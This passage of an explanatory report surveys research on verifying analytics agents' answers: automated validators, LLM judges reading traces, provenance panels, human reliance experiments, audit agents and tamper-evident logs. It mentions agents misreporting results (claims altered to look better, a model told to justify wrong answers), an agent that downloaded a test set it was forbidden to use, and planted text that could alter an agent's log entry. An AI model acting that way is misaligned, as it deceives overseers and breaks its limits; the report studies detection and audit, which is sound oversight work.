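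One of the errors they want to catch closely resembles Portland's. An agent was asked how significant one of Caterpillar's business segments was. It divided the segment's revenue by the whole company's and got 19.1%. It should have divided by the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%. The agent had retrieved both totals.

Guan and colleagues tested the validator on 357 answers, 190 of them wrong. Of the answers it accepted, 76.7% were right, compared with 56.4% for a language model simply asked to judge each answer. But the validator accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers. It rejected 65 and abstained on others. A company that relied on it would have to send most of the right answers to a person for review. The comparison somewhat favours the validator, because it could read the underlying financial tables and the judging model could not.

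The results were much better where official definitions were machine-readable. US companies file their accounts with labels for each figure and formulas for how they add up. On questions about these figures, the validator accepted only one of 96 wrong answers. A company that writes its metric definitions as code, with every filter included, could expect results closer to these than a company that keeps its definitions in documents.

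A query can also violate a metric's definition and still give the right number today. In an example from Zhu, Chen and colleagues, a company reports its January sales after subtracting refunds. The old definition subtracts a refund from the month the customer receives it, and the new one from the month of the original sale. If no customer has received a refund yet, both give the same figure for January. A saved query that still follows the old definition will therefore pass any comparison with the current data, but go wrong when the first refund arrives.

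To expose such queries, they run each one on small invented datasets designed so that the definitions give different results. One might contain a February refund for a January sale. In their main experiment, 144 query-definition pairs were wrong, but 63 of these gave the right value on the current data. Tests on eight datasets exposed 137 of the 144 and rejected none of the 36 pairs whose query agreed with the definition throughout a larger set of tests.

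The same method would work for the Portland figure. An engineer could run the query on a dataset with two ordinary calls and one test call and see whether it counts two or three. This would reveal the missing filter even in a month when nobody had tested the phones. It can't show that the company was right to exclude test calls. Zhu, Chen and colleagues assume that the definition has been approved, and they used only definitions and data they had invented.

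They also asked two small models to judge whether each query followed its definition. The models caught nearly every wrong query, but of the 33 queries that had passed every test, one model rejected 29 and the other 32. With better instructions, one model wrongly rejected 1 of the 33 but missed 36 of 104 wrong queries.

### Language models that read the trace

Larger judging models do better, especially if they can see what the agent did. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared three evaluation tools on two supply-chain analytics agents at Amazon. Every tool assessed the same saved traces of 72 test cases. Experts found at least one fault in 33 of the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge for both tools that use a language model.

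| Tool | What it examines | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals | The full trace, with a language model | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 |
| PromptFoo | The answer and some added context, with a language model | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 |
| Agenta | Text, by matching strings | 33 of 33 | 39 of 39 |

The two language-model tools found almost the same number of faulty cases, but the one without the trace raised nearly five times as many false alarms. It often lacked the data behind an answer, so it flagged sound answers as faulty. It also detected only 11% of the cases where the agent had used the wrong tools, compared with 89% for the tool with the trace. String matching flagged every case, which makes it useless as an overall check, although its hand-written patterns found most of the faulty SQL from one of the agents.

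The judging tools also found nine faults that the human reviewer had missed. In five, the agent had added a wrong filter to its query but still got correct results. In the other four, it had calculated a forecast's calibration but misread the result, calling the forecast "well-calibrated" when the data showed a consistent bias. The reviewer didn't know the metric well and accepted the agent's reading. Zhang and colleagues corrected these nine labels before calculating the final scores. This could have inflated the tools' scores, but leaving the nine cases out barely changed the results.

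The model that caught the five wrong filters had instructions listing the correct ones. Likewise, a judge can recognise that Portland's filter is missing only if it receives the company's definition along with the trace. Without the definition, it would find a sensible endpoint, a correct division and a matching answer.

Some wrong answers agree with their logs. One of the Amazon agents wrote queries that tried to take the last character of a product's identifier in a way its database doesn't support. The database returned an empty string instead of an error, so the query matched no rows and the agent reported that it had found no data. None of the 72 cases included this kind of query, and Strands Evals exposed the fault only when it generated new test questions. This suggests that a company should keep adding to its tests and should check the query when a result is empty.

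Judging models don't always give the same verdict when they evaluate the same case again. Zhang and colleagues repeated a set of evaluations five times with three judging models. On average, the trace-reading tool gave the same verdict all five times in 82% of cases, and the text-only tool did so in 92%. They conclude that such tools can help developers find patterns of failure but aren't consistent enough to block or approve a release automatically. Blocking individual answers calls for the same caution, since a manager who asked again might get a different verdict.

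### Sentences that say "because"

Explanations are the hardest sentences to check against a log. Suppose an agent writes that revenue fell from $500,000 to $450,000 because a competitor cut its prices. Software can match both figures to logged values, and the log may contain a news report about the competitor's prices. But none of this shows that the price cut caused the fall in revenue, so the explanation can be wrong even if every number matches the log.

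Some explanations are arithmetic and can be checked. If the company completed 10,000 projects at an average of $50 last year and 9,000 at $50 this year, the whole fall in revenue came from the number of projects. Thumbtack's experts expected this kind of breakdown, but the agent usually skipped it. The breakdown rules out lower revenue per project as a cause, but it doesn't explain why customers ordered fewer projects.

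An agent can easily find a plausible cause that isn't the true one. Price cuts by a competitor generally reduce sales, for example, so they sound like a reasonable explanation for a drop in sales even when something else caused it. *OR-License* (2026), which evaluates agents on operations research, includes guidance that knowing a condition would have a certain effect does not confirm that it caused the current anomaly, and that calling it the main cause requires further evidence that ranks it above the alternatives. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) notes that organisations often base decisions on weak correlational evidence and that the consequences of blaming the wrong cause are often invisible. A wrong total is easier to notice because it can conflict with another report.

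Researchers can measure the accuracy of explanations only when they know the true cause. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) therefore uses simulated online advertising campaigns. The simulator introduces a hidden change, such as a higher bid or a product going out of stock, and generates the resulting data with realistic noise. The agent then investigates with SQL and Python and chooses from twelve diagnoses, one of which is normal variation.

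Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested without special training. In 68.6% of cases, it identified the cause and, where relevant, the exact group of customers or placements affected. The simulation included 20 cases with no cause. Opus 5 recognised these 87% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 30% of the time and otherwise usually gave a cause that didn't exist. Training a smaller model with rewards for correct diagnoses raised its overall score from 63.7% to 75.7%, but its accuracy on the cases without a cause fell from 76% to 49%. Real questions are harder in that the true cause may not be on any list.

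A manager who asks why handling time rose is assuming that there is a reason, and an analytics agent may likewise supply one without evidence. The agent should first check whether the change is larger than the usual month-to-month variation. It can then look for evidence that distinguishes between possible causes. If it attributes the rise to a new phone menu, for example, the rise should have started when the menu did, and teams that kept the old menu should not show it.

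Software could still help by flagging words such as "because" and "due to" in such sentences, and showing the explanation as a possibility to investigate unless a person has confirmed it. Thumbtack's golden answers can list causal claims that the agent must not make. Lunyakin's design labels the link between a fact and a change in the accounts as causal, supporting or correlational, and records a confidence score, the source and the person who confirmed the link. A reader could then see that Portland's manager, not the model, had blamed the phone menu. Lunyakin has not tested these labels, because the filings in the experiment contained no commentary of this kind.

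## Whether people who see the provenance panel catch errors

Suppose the Portland manager receives the wrong answer of 7.0 minutes with a provenance panel that lists the endpoint, the dates and the division. The panel is useful if the Portland manager rejects this answer and the Seattle manager, whose figure is right, accepts theirs. Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones is called appropriate reliance. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

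Trusting an agent is different from relying on it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, treat trust as a belief about an AI system and reliance as what a person does with its output. A manager may distrust the agent and still copy its figure into a schedule because there is no time to check. Satisfaction with the interface is separate from both. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on designs that made people think before taking an AI's advice. The designs reduced overreliance, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings.

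*Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) recommends testing whether users can identify errors, which requires showing them some answers that the researchers know to be wrong. A survey of managers' satisfaction with a provenance panel would reveal little about whether it helps them catch errors.

### Linking each figure to its steps

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel designed for people who don't read code. In its example, a product manager asks a chatbot where mobile shoppers abroad run into difficulty. The chatbot replies that 31.30% of South African users leave between putting an item in the cart and checking out. The manager can't tell whether this is a share of all South African mobile visits or only of those with something in the cart. Commercial chatbots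 often offer the Python code behind such an answer, but here the calculation is split between two pieces of code.

In Law and Li's system, the agent calls tools that build a reference table. A row defines a group of visits, such as those from mobile devices. A column applies a calculation to each group, such as the share of visits that reach each stage of a purchase, and filters narrow the groups further. Each cell stores both the result and the steps that produced it. When the model writes its answer, it puts a tag around each figure with the identifier of the stored value behind it. A tag can also combine values. The one around 31.30% subtracts the share of visits that reached the checkout from the share that added an item to the cart:

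67.3% − 36.0% = 31.3%.

When the manager hovers over the figure, a panel shows the device and country filters, the stages of the purchase and the subtraction. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all South African mobile visits. As a share of those in which the shopper added an item, it would be 31.3 / 67.3, or about 46.5%.

The tools record each step as it runs, but the model chooses which cell to cite for each figure, so it could cite the wrong one.

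### Two experiments with 90 people each

Law and colleagues tested the panel in two experiments, each with a different group of 90 people recruited online whose work involved data analysis. In each experiment, 30 people saw citations with the panel, 30 saw Python code with its output, and 30 saw no explanation. Participants rated ten statements about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). All ten statements were right in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

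| Mean rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Right statements, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong statements, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Chatbot's overall reliability, first experiment | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot's overall reliability, second experiment | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

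Every statement in the first experiment was correct, so anything that made people more willing to believe the statements would have raised their scores, even if their judgment was no better. Citations had no clear advantage over code in perceived accuracy, but people with citations felt they understood the agent's steps better (2.40 against 1.47 on a similar scale).

Two of the four wrong statements in the second experiment misreported a correct calculation, for example by turning 1,844 times into "over 2,000 times". The other two came from calculations that lacked a filter. One stated that email brought in 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had covered visitors of all ages. Portland's error is of this kind.

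People who saw citations firmly rejected the wrong statements, but the researchers had marked the errors. The wrong figure and the discrepancy in the panel both appeared in red, while the code had no such marks. The rating of −2.17 therefore shows that people heed marked errors, but we can't tell from it whether they would find unmarked ones. To mark Portland's 7.0 minutes in red, the system would have to detect that test calls had been wrongly included, and it could then correct the answer instead.

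The marks were also perfectly accurate, whereas a real checking system would make mistakes. If a panel marked some errors and missed others, readers might assume that any figure not marked in red was right. Participants also didn't have to decide to look at the panel, because it was already open beside each statement, with a cursor pointing at the figure.

The group shown code provides some evidence on whether people catch errors that aren't marked. People with no explanation rated the wrong statements higher than the right ones, so they evidently couldn't tell which were wrong. People with code rated the right statements 2.40 and the wrong ones 0.03, even though 16 of the 30 had no coding experience or described themselves as beginners. Seeing the code without the errors marked made people more doubtful of the wrong statements, but on average they were still undecided about them.

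Ratings are not decisions, either. Law and colleagues point out that someone who recognises a wrong figure may not know how to correct it.

### Passages and explanations compared

Irons and colleagues tested which kind of evidence best helps people judge an answer. In their study, 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong, and the errors were not marked. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

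| Measure | Full article | Matching paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

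The two calculated rows follow approximately from the two above them. Let r be the share of right answers that a group accepted and w the share of wrong ones. With 70% of the answers right,

answers accepted = 0.7r + 0.3w

correct judgments = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w).

For the group with explanations, these equal 0.865 and 0.808, which gives w ≈ 0.60 and r ≈ 0.98.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, yet people with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either of the other groups. This difference barely shows in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right. If an analytics agent is right 95% of the time, a manager who accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

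The explanations may have been unusually misleading. The researchers had a small open-weight model write them and told it to justify every answer, even wrong ones, but they told participants that a different AI would check each answer. The model still sometimes contradicted a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that give the case for and against an answer.

People who saw the matching paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the right answers. Those who saw the full article took longest but were the most accurate on details that required a list or a summary, where a few paragraphs could easily omit something. A provenance panel that shortens the record for convenience could also leave out something people need to check the answer.

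These results describe people who looked at the evidence, because the analysis left out articles for which a participant had opened little or none of it.

### How analysts check their own work

In an earlier study, Ken Gu and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts check AI-written analyses. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) report in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that the analysts usually began by asking what the tool had done and turned to the data once something looked wrong. A panel that lists steps suits this habit. But Portland's steps look normal, so they wouldn't prompt the manager to examine the calls.

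O'Brien and colleagues analysed accounts in which 506 researchers described a recent task where they had used AI to write code. Over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code to check it, 22.5% mentioned inspecting its output and 19.4% mentioned reading the code. Only 2.8% mentioned using a set of automated tests, 2.0% asking another person and 0.4% asking another AI. Running the code reveals a crash, but a query that lacks a required filter runs without an error. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they had checked. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves, so an employee's assurance that an answer has been checked is weak evidence. The accounts cover only what people remembered to write down, so some probably did more than they reported.

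Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, on their own tissue images for about an hour each. They counted 104 brief glances at results, 75 close inspections and 22 returns for another look. The biologists consulted images in 101 of the recorded events, the agent's explanations in 50 and its code in 31. All ten said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code.

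The agent produced only static pictures in these sessions, so four of the biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer to see the result. One of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

Inspection could resolve doubts about the agent's work, but it could also fail to catch errors. One biologist doubted a processed image, compared it with the raw data and found that the agent had been right. Another noticed unusually large cells and, drawing on expert knowledge, reasonably but wrongly attributed them to the type of tissue. The agent had actually caused the problem by choosing an unsuitable method. A Portland manager who saw many very short calls might similarly conclude that customers had been asking easy questions.

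Hugie and colleagues did not check whether the analyses were correct, so their counts can't show whether closer inspection caught more errors. The biologists preferred images, which suggests that an analytics panel should include a view of the data where possible, such as a chart of Portland's call lengths.

### How often people open the evidence

There appears to be no published figure for how often employees open a provenance panel in everyday work. Chen and colleagues report that a third of chat sessions with LinkedIn's query-writing assistant led someone to paste its code into an editor, but they don't report how often users checked the code. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long trial of a workplace assistant with 55 users, who often encountered incorrect or untraceable citations. Some of them must have checked the citations, but the paper gives no figures for how many did or how often.

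Measurements of how often people look at cited sources in other settings vary widely. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), paid participants asked a chatbot their own questions and could inspect a source by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and more than half of the participants never did. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

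People open evidence more often when it is short and close to hand. In a trial of explanations for software security warnings, described in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 12 of 16 participants opened explanations of single steps, for a total of 134 times. Only 6 opened the longer analysis, for a total of 12 times. The participants knew they were in a study of explanations, so they probably opened both kinds more often than they would in ordinary work.

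A reader catches an error through the panel only by opening it and then recognising the mistake. If a manager opened the panel for 9.8% of answers and then recognised 81% of the errors, as people with matching paragraphs did, the panel would catch

0.098 × 0.81 ≈ 0.08,

or about 8% of wrong answers. The two rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration. The true share would be higher if people opened the panel mainly for answers that looked suspicious, but the errors that matter most in analytics look plausible. It makes sense to put the team, the period and the main exclusions in the answer itself, where nobody has to open anything to see them.

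### Cheaper checking or false credibility

Supporters of provenance argue that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is tedious, so a good record will lead to more and better checks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) observed 16 people answering factual questions with ChatGPT. On 11 occasions they gave the right answer although ChatGPT's was wrong, and on 7 of these they had checked sources. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after looking at the sources. People checked sources on 30 occasions in total, and on 4 of these they still accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT. A larger controlled experiment followed. According to Law and colleagues' summary, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

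In a study by Lin and colleagues, eight participants checked a model's answers against documents. When provenance was missing or inadequate, they often went back to searching for keywords. BLIP keeps only sentences that reproduce the answer, and participants judged that its excerpts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time.

The opposing argument is that a record makes an answer look checked when nobody has checked it. Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when they were random links taken from other people's questions, though relevant links raised it more. People who checked a citation reported lower trust in the answer, but checking may not have been the cause, because sceptical people may check more. According to Hugie and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in an older experiment that explanations made people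 more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

Both arguments can be true because they mostly describe different readers. Sources help people who read them, but just seeing that an answer has sources reassures people who don't. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, for nine out of ten cited answers, nobody looked at the sources. Reading is not always enough, since people in Irons and colleagues' study read the explanations and still accepted 60% of the wrong answers. Those explanations included a recommended verdict, while the matching paragraphs left readers to decide for themselves.

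Most of this evidence concerns factual questions, where a good source states the answer outright. A business average comes from a calculation, and *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) warns that a reader checking by eye may not notice when a valid query answers a different question. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because a list of steps contains only what the agent did. A panel could make them visible by showing the filters that the definition requires beside the filters that the query applied. Portland's manager would then see "exclude internal test calls" with no matching filter beside it. None of these studies tested such a panel, and it would work only for requirements that the company had written down.

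### Specialist reviewers and sampling

Sometimes a person other than the asker is better placed to audit an answer. Whoever maintains the definition of handling time knows that test calls don't count, and so would be more likely to question the 412 calls. But specialists are expensive, and they make mistakes too, like the reviewer at Amazon who accepted an agent's incorrect claim that a forecast was well calibrated.

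A company can spread specialists' time further by having them review a random sample of answers. If a fault affects a share p of answers and a reviewer always recognises it, the chance of finding it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1% of answers, the reviewer must examine 299 randomly selected answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the reviewer recognises the fault only half the time, it takes 598 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it. Random selection matters because it includes plausible answers that nobody questioned, which Anthropic says it has no robust way to catch. Random review won't protect the manager who has already drawn up November's schedule, so the company should also review answers behind large decisions before anyone acts on them.

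### A second agent that reads the record

A second agent can read far more of the record than a person can. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent* for scientific research, where a single project can produce tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system runs analyses over many rounds and saves every request, result and version of the code. A separate audit agent can search these files and answer questions about them. Its read-only form has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. Another form can rerun an analysis, but it writes to a separate folder, leaving the original record unchanged.

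In one test, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol looked for the false claims. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.965 when it had the full record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the agent evidently missed most of the alterations.

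The organisation of the record also mattered. When the researchers repeated the test on two other research systems with less orderly records, the auditors did worse. In one case, a report had inflated the coverage of some measurements from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found pointed to another file for the true value. In another case, a warning was missing from the report, and none of the three auditors noticed.

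This test measures only whether a report agrees with its record, and Portland's 7.0 minutes would pass it.

In a second experiment, eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted in a paper about predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full record and the audit agent.

| Mean per reviewer | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
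|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Participants with the audit agent reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of the 21 reported by participants without it. Some of the other reported problems may also have been real, since the paper could have contained faults that nobody had inserted. Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. One group received both the agent and the fuller record and the other received neither, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

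The reviewers did not accept everything the audit agent reported. One used a figure in the paper to dispute an error the agent had flagged, and the agent withdrew the claim.

Audits of the system's own projects also found faults nobody had planted, including some in the method. In a genetics project, the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, which made no biological sense and compromised that round's conclusion. In another project, an audit agent traced some of the data to a test set the system was not supposed to use and identified the round in which the system had downloaded the file. Queen and colleagues could then restore the project to an earlier point and continue from there.

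A business answer usually involves a few calls rather than months of research, so a second agent would have much less to search. Deciding what to do with its findings is harder. If the interface displays only the agent's verdict, the manager may accept wrong answers more readily, as people did when shown a model's explanation. In Hugie and colleagues' study, biologists glanced at the checks from Claude Science's built-in AI reviewer in 13 of the 18 events that involved them. A second agent would probably help more if it sent each doubt to whoever owns the definition, with a link to the call and filter in question.

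## Keeping the log trustworthy, private and long enough

A specialist or second agent who checks an answer against its record has to assume that the record is still what the software wrote at the time. If the Portland manager schedules too few people because of the incorrect figure of 7.0 minutes, someone may later have a motive to change the log.

A log is usable as evidence if it has four properties:

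- **Complete capture:** it contains every call the agent made.
- **Integrity:** nobody has changed it since.
- **Attribution:** it identifies the person who asked and the version of the agent that answered.
- **Availability:** an auditor can find and read the entry months later.

### Who writes the log

A model's account of its own run is weak evidence, so the agent should not write its own log or be able to edit it. Redpanda's *AI agent audit trails*, a blog post from December 2026, calls an agent's account of its actions "testimony from the actor that caused the problem". Redpanda sells software that captures audit trails, but the argument holds regardless. For example, planted text that changes an agent's answer could also change its log entry.

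The wrapper is better placed to write the log because every permitted call passes through it. It can write an entry before it forwards a call, and refuse the call if the write fails. But the wrapper also needs auditing, since it controls whose data the manager may see, so its account should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them.

The wrapper's log can be checked against the data systems' own logs. If the phone system recorded 51 requests from the agent's credential last week and the wrapper recorded 50, one call bypassed the wrapper. This comparison works only if no other program uses that credential.

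Redpanda recommends recording the agent's identity separately from that of the person it acted for. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, add that a human approval should carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log can enter an approver's name. Their design also records a content hash of the agent's program and tools, which reveals changes made without a new version number. A company that uses a vendor's model can't hash the model itself, so it has to log the version name the vendor reports.

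Availability also depends on how the log is organised. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated investigations, a keyword search for a policy check returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. The comparison favours their system, because they wrote the questions themselves and tested it against plain text logs.

### A hash chain with three records

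A hash function H turns any text into a code of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single character of the text gives an unrelated code. A hash chain includes each record's hash in the calculation of the next:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))

The symbol ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The chain needs a fixed starting value, h(0). *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS". Here is a chain for the Portland answer, with invented codes shortened to four characters.

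| i | Record | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The endpoint returned 2,884 minutes over 412 calls | H(GENESIS ‖ record 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | 2,884 / 412 = 7.0 | H(7c1e ‖ record 2) = b08a |
| 3 | The answer was "7.0 minutes" | H(b08a ‖ record 3) = 52d9 |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide that the endpoint included test calls, and changes record 1 to 2,816 minutes over 352 calls. An auditor's software recalculates the first hash and gets e3f5 instead of 7c1e. If the administrator has also replaced 7c1e with e3f5, the check fails at record 2, because H(e3f5 ‖ record 2) is not b08a.

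The administrator could recalculate all three hashes almost instantly. The altered chain would then be consistent, but end in a different hash, such as 91c0 instead of 52d9. Only someone who had kept a copy of 52d9 elsewhere could detect the change. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore supplies its latest hash on request, so that the company can save it in storage that the log's administrators can't alter.

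A copy of the latest hash also shows whether records have been deleted from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still pass every check, but an auditor who holds 52d9 knows that a record followed b08a. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because, in their design, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, and no entry follows the last.

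A hash cannot reveal a call that nobody logged. If the agent had also queried the staff directory through a direct connection, the three records above would be unchanged and every code would still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee completeness. A hash chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was logged.

The idea is older than language models. *VCT* (2026) traces it to a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, which protects the entries written before an attacker takes over the logging computer. Entries written afterwards can't be trusted. If the company copies the latest hash to separate storage every hour, the attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries from before the takeover without being detected.

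### Merkle trees and append-only storage

To check one answer with a hash chain, an auditor needs all the records between that answer and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree shortens this. The software hashes each record in a batch, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one code, the root, remains. For four records, the root is

H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄)),

where h₁ to h₄ are the hashes of the separate records. To prove that record 1 belongs to the batch, the company supplies the record, h₂ and the combined hash of the other pair. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with a saved copy, without seeing the other three records. In a batch of 100, the proof needs only seven hashes.

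Append-only storage accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They also tested publishing the root of each batch on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This would let two companies settle a dispute without first agreeing on whom to trust. Most analytics agents answer a company's own staff, so they have little need for a public record.

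Protecting the log takes little time or storage. The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. At that size, a company that logs ten entries for each of 5,000 questions a day needs about 9 gigabytes a year. Storing the contents of the results can take far more space and creates most of the privacy risk.

### Personal data in the log

The log is a new store of personal data, and it can hold more than the wrapper allowed the model to see. A manager might type "Why has May Jordan been so slow since coming back from sick leave?" The question contains Jordan's name and health information, the parameters may contain Jordan's staff number, and the result may contain several hundred of Jordan's calls. The log also contains information about the manager, whose questions over a month about the cost of each worker could reveal unannounced plans for redundancies.

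The company has to decide how much of each result to keep. This matters when the underlying data changes later, as it did when the late upload described earlier moved Seattle's average from 430 to 435 seconds by the spring.

| What the log keeps | What an auditor can prove in the spring | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The full result | The agent received 1,935,000 seconds over 4,500 calls, which gives 430 | Whether the endpoint added up the calls correctly |
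| A hash of the result | The agent received a different result from the one the endpoint returns now | What the agent received, unless someone kept a copy |
| The query alone | The query now gives 435 | Whether the data changed or the agent misquoted the result |

A hash is much more useful if the company also keeps dated copies of its phone records. The auditor can then run the query on the copy from 2 November, and a matching hash proves that the agent received that result. For this to work, the software must write results in one fixed format, because 1935000 and 1935000.0 have different hashes. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a format with strict rules for numbers and field order.

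A plain hash does not hide a staff number, because anyone can hash every possible number and find the match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, and storing that value with the contents rather than with the hash.

It therefore makes sense to treat totals and individual records differently. The two Seattle totals are small and describe a whole team, so the log can keep them in full. For a question that required 40 call comments, the log could keep a hash of the comments permanently and an encrypted copy for a limited time.

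### Who can read the log

Few people need the whole log. The manager needs only the records of their own questions. If a colleague opens the same provenance panel through a forwarded link, the interface should apply the colleague's permissions, or the colleague could use the panel to bypass row-level security. Administrators can keep the storage running without being able to decrypt its contents. The system should also log each access to the log, since an auditor could otherwise read May Jordan's history without any record of it.

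In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log holds hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name, while the encrypted contents are stored elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and can't calculate the others from them.

The people in the data may have a right to some of this information too. In the June 2023 case *Pankki S*, the EU's highest court held that a bank's customer could find out when and why the bank's employees had consulted the customer's data, but was not normally entitled to the employees' names. An employee could make a similar request about an agent's queries, but the company could answer it only if the log linked each query to the people whose data it returned.

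### Deleting contents without breaking the chain

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions, such as when the law requires the company to keep it or the company needs it for a legal claim. Deleting a record from an ordinary hash chain breaks every later link. If the chain covers only a hash of each record's contents, the company can delete the contents and leave the hash in place.

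When the retention period ends, the software in *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old rows, marks the rows as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. The chain still passes every check, and an auditor can still see that a call took place and whether the system allowed it.

Copies of the contents may survive in backups. If the contents are encrypted, destroying the key makes every copy unreadable at once. But Bindschaedler and colleagues' keys are poorly suited to deleting one entry, because the software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, and anyone who still has the batch key can calculate the deleted key again. To erase one entry, the company would have to protect the other entries with new keys and then destroy the batch key. Independent random keys would make this easier, but the company would have to store one for every entry.

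Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does depends partly on what the remaining details reveal. An entry showing that somebody queried worker 48213's sick leave on 14 October is still about that worker, even if the result is unreadable.

The company also has to find the right entries. May Jordan might appear as a staff number in one entry, as W-19 in another and as "May" in a typed question. An index of everyone mentioned would help, but it would be another sensitive database.

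### Which analytics agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The proposed changes to the GDPR are separate and not yet law.

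Many internal analytics agents will fall outside the high-risk rules, because the list of sensitive uses is exhaustive and does not include answering questions about sales, stock or costs. It does include evaluating workers. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a system falls under this use if it is intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, which includes the speed of their output. Leaving the final decision to a human manager does not change the classification.

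Suppose the company opens a support team in Dublin and sets up an agent for each of these tasks.

| Task | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report the whole team's average handling time to plan staffing | Not high-risk | The figure does not evaluate an individual |
| Rank workers by handling time for their manager | High-risk | The ranking evaluates individual performance |
| Send workers their own sales figures beside the company average, and show them to nobody else | Not high-risk | The draft guidelines give almost the same example |
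| Compile attendance that workers entered themselves into a monthly report for managers | Exempt | It is a preparatory task, without scores, flags or recommendations |

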